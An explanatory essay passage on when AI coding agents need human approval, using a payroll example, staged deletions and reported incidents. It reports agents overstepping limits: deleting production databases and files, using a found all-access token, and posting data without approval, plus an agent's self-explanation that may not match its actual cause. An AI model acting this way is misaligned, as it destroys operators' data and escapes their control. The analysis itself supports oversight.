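| Alter a payroll rule | In laws and contracts, often outside the repository | Partly, by recalculating past pay | The code yes, the payments with difficulty | Yes | Settle the rule, check worked examples and accept the change |
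| Delete a database column in production | Often not, because unknown programs may use it | Partly, from logs | Only from a copy | If the law requires the company to keep the data | Approve the final deletion |
| Change access rights | Partly, since exceptions often go unrecorded | Only if the change gives too little access | The setting yes, a leak no | Usually, the owner of the data | Approve any wider access |

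The payroll rule needs the most human input. Suppose a new union contract lowers the overtime threshold from 40 hours a week to 38 and, unlike the old contract, counts paid leave towards it. A manager asks an agent to "start overtime at 38 hours" but doesn't mention leave. An employee who earns $30 an hour then works 36 hours and takes six hours of paid leave. The contract entitles the employee to $1,320, with time and a half for the last four hours, but the program pays $1,260 because it still doesn't count leave towards the threshold.

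The agent's tests would pass, and recalculated payslips would differ from the old ones only for people who worked more than 38 hours, as the request implies. If 200 employees a week were underpaid in this way, the company would owe them $48,000 after four weeks. Someone who had read the contract could have found the mistake by checking one payslip.

A team can sometimes get a better answer to these questions by making the change differently. Deleting a column destroys data at once, but the team could work in steps:

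1. An agent searches the code and the database's logs for anything that reads the column.
2. The agent renames the column, which keeps the data but makes most forgotten programs fail with an error.
3. The team waits until rare jobs, such as the year-end run, have had a chance to fail, and restores the old name if one does.
4. The agent copies the data to an archive and deletes the column.

In most systems, only the deletion would need a person's approval, because the team could reverse the renaming in seconds. In a system where even a brief failure is expensive, a person should approve the renaming too.

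Access rights are harder to make safe in this way. When an agent gives employees too much access, everything keeps working, so nobody has a reason to complain, as they soon would if they had too little. The company can withdraw the access later, but that does not undo anything employees have already read. The Information reports that an engineer at Meta used an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's technical question, and the agent posted its advice on an internal forum without the engineer's approval. As a result, sensitive company and user data was exposed to employees who were not authorised to see it. Meta confirmed the incident and said that "no user data was mishandled".

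### Databases deleted by mistake

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports the founder's account. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. It found a mismatched credential and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which held the production database. The deletion took about nine seconds, and the disruption lasted 30 hours.

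Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, the company that hosted the database. The agent found an access token, a stored key that authorises requests, on the user's computer. The token gave access to everything in the account, although Railway also offers tokens limited to one workspace or project. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the agent used an older route that deleted the volume immediately. That route also made the backups look unavailable, but Railway still had them and restored the data.

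PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, blamed the loss on the agent and the lack of any confirmation step at Railway, while Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a token that permitted everything. Both explanations are probably right, since a token with fewer permissions, a delay before deletion or a better decision by the agent would each have prevented the loss. Crane also published an explanation generated by the agent, which said it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This is weak evidence, because a model can generate a plausible explanation of an action that doesn't match what caused it.

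A newer model made a similar mistake three months later. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. It's my fault") that Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it. The developer had not limited the agent's permissions, and backups restored only part of the data. In September, SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reported another deletion with a different cause. Junctions are links that make a Windows folder appear in a second place, so a program that follows one while deleting can remove files far from where it started.

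Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells protection against such damage. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of tasks that agents completed safely. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites.

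### Amazon's disputed outages

The role of agents in Amazon's better-known failures is less clear. According to the Financial Times, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes in December 2025. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* repeats the newspaper's claim that Kiro decided to delete and re-create the environment it was working in. The reported outage lasted 13 hours.

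Amazon attributes the outage to "misconfigured access controls", not AI. It says the outage affected one cost-reporting service in one of 39 regions, that no customers asked about it, and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. Gizmodo replies that an agent made this error, although a person could have made it too.

These explanations are compatible, because an agent can delete an environment only if someone has permitted it to. In PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*, an AWS spokesperson says Kiro asks for authorisation before every action unless users configure it otherwise. If the newspaper is right about what Kiro did, someone had presumably changed that setting or approved the action.

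In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week, including one that kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes an internal document that originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents. Someone deleted that reference before the meeting where managers were to discuss the outages, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions.

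Amazon replies that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In the incident involving the tool, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that it had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon calls the cause "unrelated to AI", which is hard to reconcile with its own description. But if its account is accurate, the outages are poor evidence about agent-written code. Eini's *Using AI agents in long-lived software projects* attributes Amazon's failures to AI-generated code supervised by other AI systems, which Amazon's account contradicts.

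Reports of Amazon's new rules also conflict. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) repeats a Financial Times report that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies introducing any new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 critical systems, in which engineers must document their changes and get two reviews before deployment.

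Both could be true if the reset applies to every change to those systems, whether or not the engineer used AI. AWS similarly made peer review mandatory for production access after the December outage. Such a rule is easier to enforce than one for AI-assisted changes, because nobody has to work out how much of a change came from an agent. It also covers a person who acts on an agent's bad advice, as Amazon's engineer did.

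### Limits that do not depend on attention

Approval rules work only if the person approving pays attention, and in Anthropic's test people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. Suppose a company's agents issue 50,000 commands a day and one in 100,000 would destroy something important. Without approvals, the company would have a destructive command every two days on average, or every 20 days with a model that made a tenth as many such mistakes. Adding approvals as weak as those in Anthropic's test would lengthen the two days to only 2.3. Removing the agents' permission to delete production data would prevent every deletion that needs that permission, whichever model the company used.

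Railway has made several changes of this kind. Deletions through the older route, including deletions of backups, now take 48 hours to become final. Its newer connection for AI tools uses short-lived tokens and lets the user choose which projects an agent can access. Teams can also review a batch of setup changes before any takes effect. Railway sells its own agent, so it has an interest in steering customers towards these routes, but the delay would have prevented the immediate loss at PocketOS.

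Crane wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, such as a reply to an email or text message. This would be safer than a prompt in the agent's window, because the agent could not approve its own request unless it had access to the user's messages. It would help only if confirmations were rare, since people tire of frequent ones.

A team can combine permission limits with a staged release like Rootly's. Staging suits a library upgrade, because a fault would affect only a few customers and the team could restore the old version. It offers little protection when an agent deletes a shared column, because every user loses the column at once.

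Other rules concern the model's behaviour. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. If the agent at PocketOS had followed such a code, it would have reported the mismatched credential and stopped. Nobody knows how reliably Microsoft's models would comply, because the company had not yet used the draft in training. It plans to revise it to guide development from 2027.

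Many companies have looser arrangements. Fortune (2026) describes firms pressing engineers to produce more and more code with AI, often without proper oversight.

### Who has to answer by law

Financial law holds people and companies responsible whatever tools they use. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It makes a firm's management body ultimately responsible for its technology risks and requires the firm to record, test, approve and verify changes to its systems. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify its financial reports and take responsibility for the controls behind them. Neither law requires executives to read code, but companies usually keep a record of who approved each change to a system that supplies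 data for the accounts.

DO-178C, the main safety standard for aircraft software, requires someone other than the developer to carry out many of the checks on the most critical code. A tool may do these checks instead, but if nobody verifies its output, the developer usually has to qualify the tool first by showing that it does the job dependably. A language model that can give different answers to the same question would be hard to qualify, so a proof checker is a much better candidate.

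The person responsible for a change may not be a programmer. A head of payroll could not review the overtime code, but could check ten worked examples of payslips, including one with paid leave. A team should therefore have its agents produce evidence that the responsible person can judge, as well as a list of changed lines.

Someone also has to remain responsible for a change for as long as it could cause a fault. In an October 2026 memo to Amazon's software engineers, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) recommends measuring engineers by long-term outcomes. Terkowitz calls measures such as token use and the number of code changes deeply flawed, but acknowledges that outcomes can be slow to appear and hard to trace. If an engineer's agent introduces a fault in February that appears only at year-end, the engineer may have changed teams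 by then, so each part of an old system needs an owner in addition to the author of each change.

### What better models would change

Better models would reduce the need for people to explain what a system should do, especially where the evidence exists but is scattered. In *Prompt to Prod* (Swerdlow, 2026), the online gaming company Roblox describes extracting institutional knowledge from past code reviews as part of its move to fully autonomous development. Supporters of full delegation can also reply that a good agent asks when something is missing, and that stronger models will detect more gaps. A stronger model might have flagged that Amazon's wiki was out of date. But it could not have found the leave clause without access to the union contract, and when a contract does not cover a case, someone with authority over pay has to decide. If agents asked about such gaps, people would spend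 their time answering questions instead of reading code.

The need for people to look for errors could fall the most. Models already write better tests than they did a year ago, and a team can give them more ways to compare a change with the old version. Supporters of full delegation can now also point to mathematically proven limits on what an agent will do. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) describes AWS Greenlight, a service Amazon released in preview in December 2026. A customer writes rules for an agent, and the service uses automated reasoning to prove that the agent will stay within them. Amazon presents it as an alternative to making agents wait for human approval.

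If the proofs hold in practice, they would be more reliable than a tired reviewer. But the only evidence so far is the vendor's description, and a proof covers only the rule someone wrote. A rule against deleting production data would have stopped the PocketOS agent only if the system had correctly labelled that volume as production. A rule that overtime starts at 38 hours would not have corrected the payslips. People would still have to choose the rules and check the labels, which is close to what supporters of oversight through checks recommend.

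Better models make irreversible mistakes less common, but those that still happen can't be undone, and a company that runs ten times as many agents could cancel out a tenfold improvement. Supporters of full delegation reasonably suggest making actions reversible so that agents can proceed without approval. Railway does this for databases by delaying deletion for 48 hours. But a delay only helps if someone notices the error before it ends. Staff might not notice an underpayment until the end of the month, and delaying deletion doesn't help when an agent has already exposed data. Widening access to sensitive data will therefore probably need human approval for longer than deleting a column will.

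Even if models become more capable, someone will still have to answer for each change, because a company cannot pass its legal duties to software. For most changes, it is reasonable for that person not to read the change itself, and existing financial rules seem to let a manager answer for a whole system of agents. The manager's approval would mean little without the power to stop the agents and a regular sample of their failures. Where a standard requires an independent check of each critical part of the software, regulators would have to accept an agent as the checker before people could stop doing those checks.
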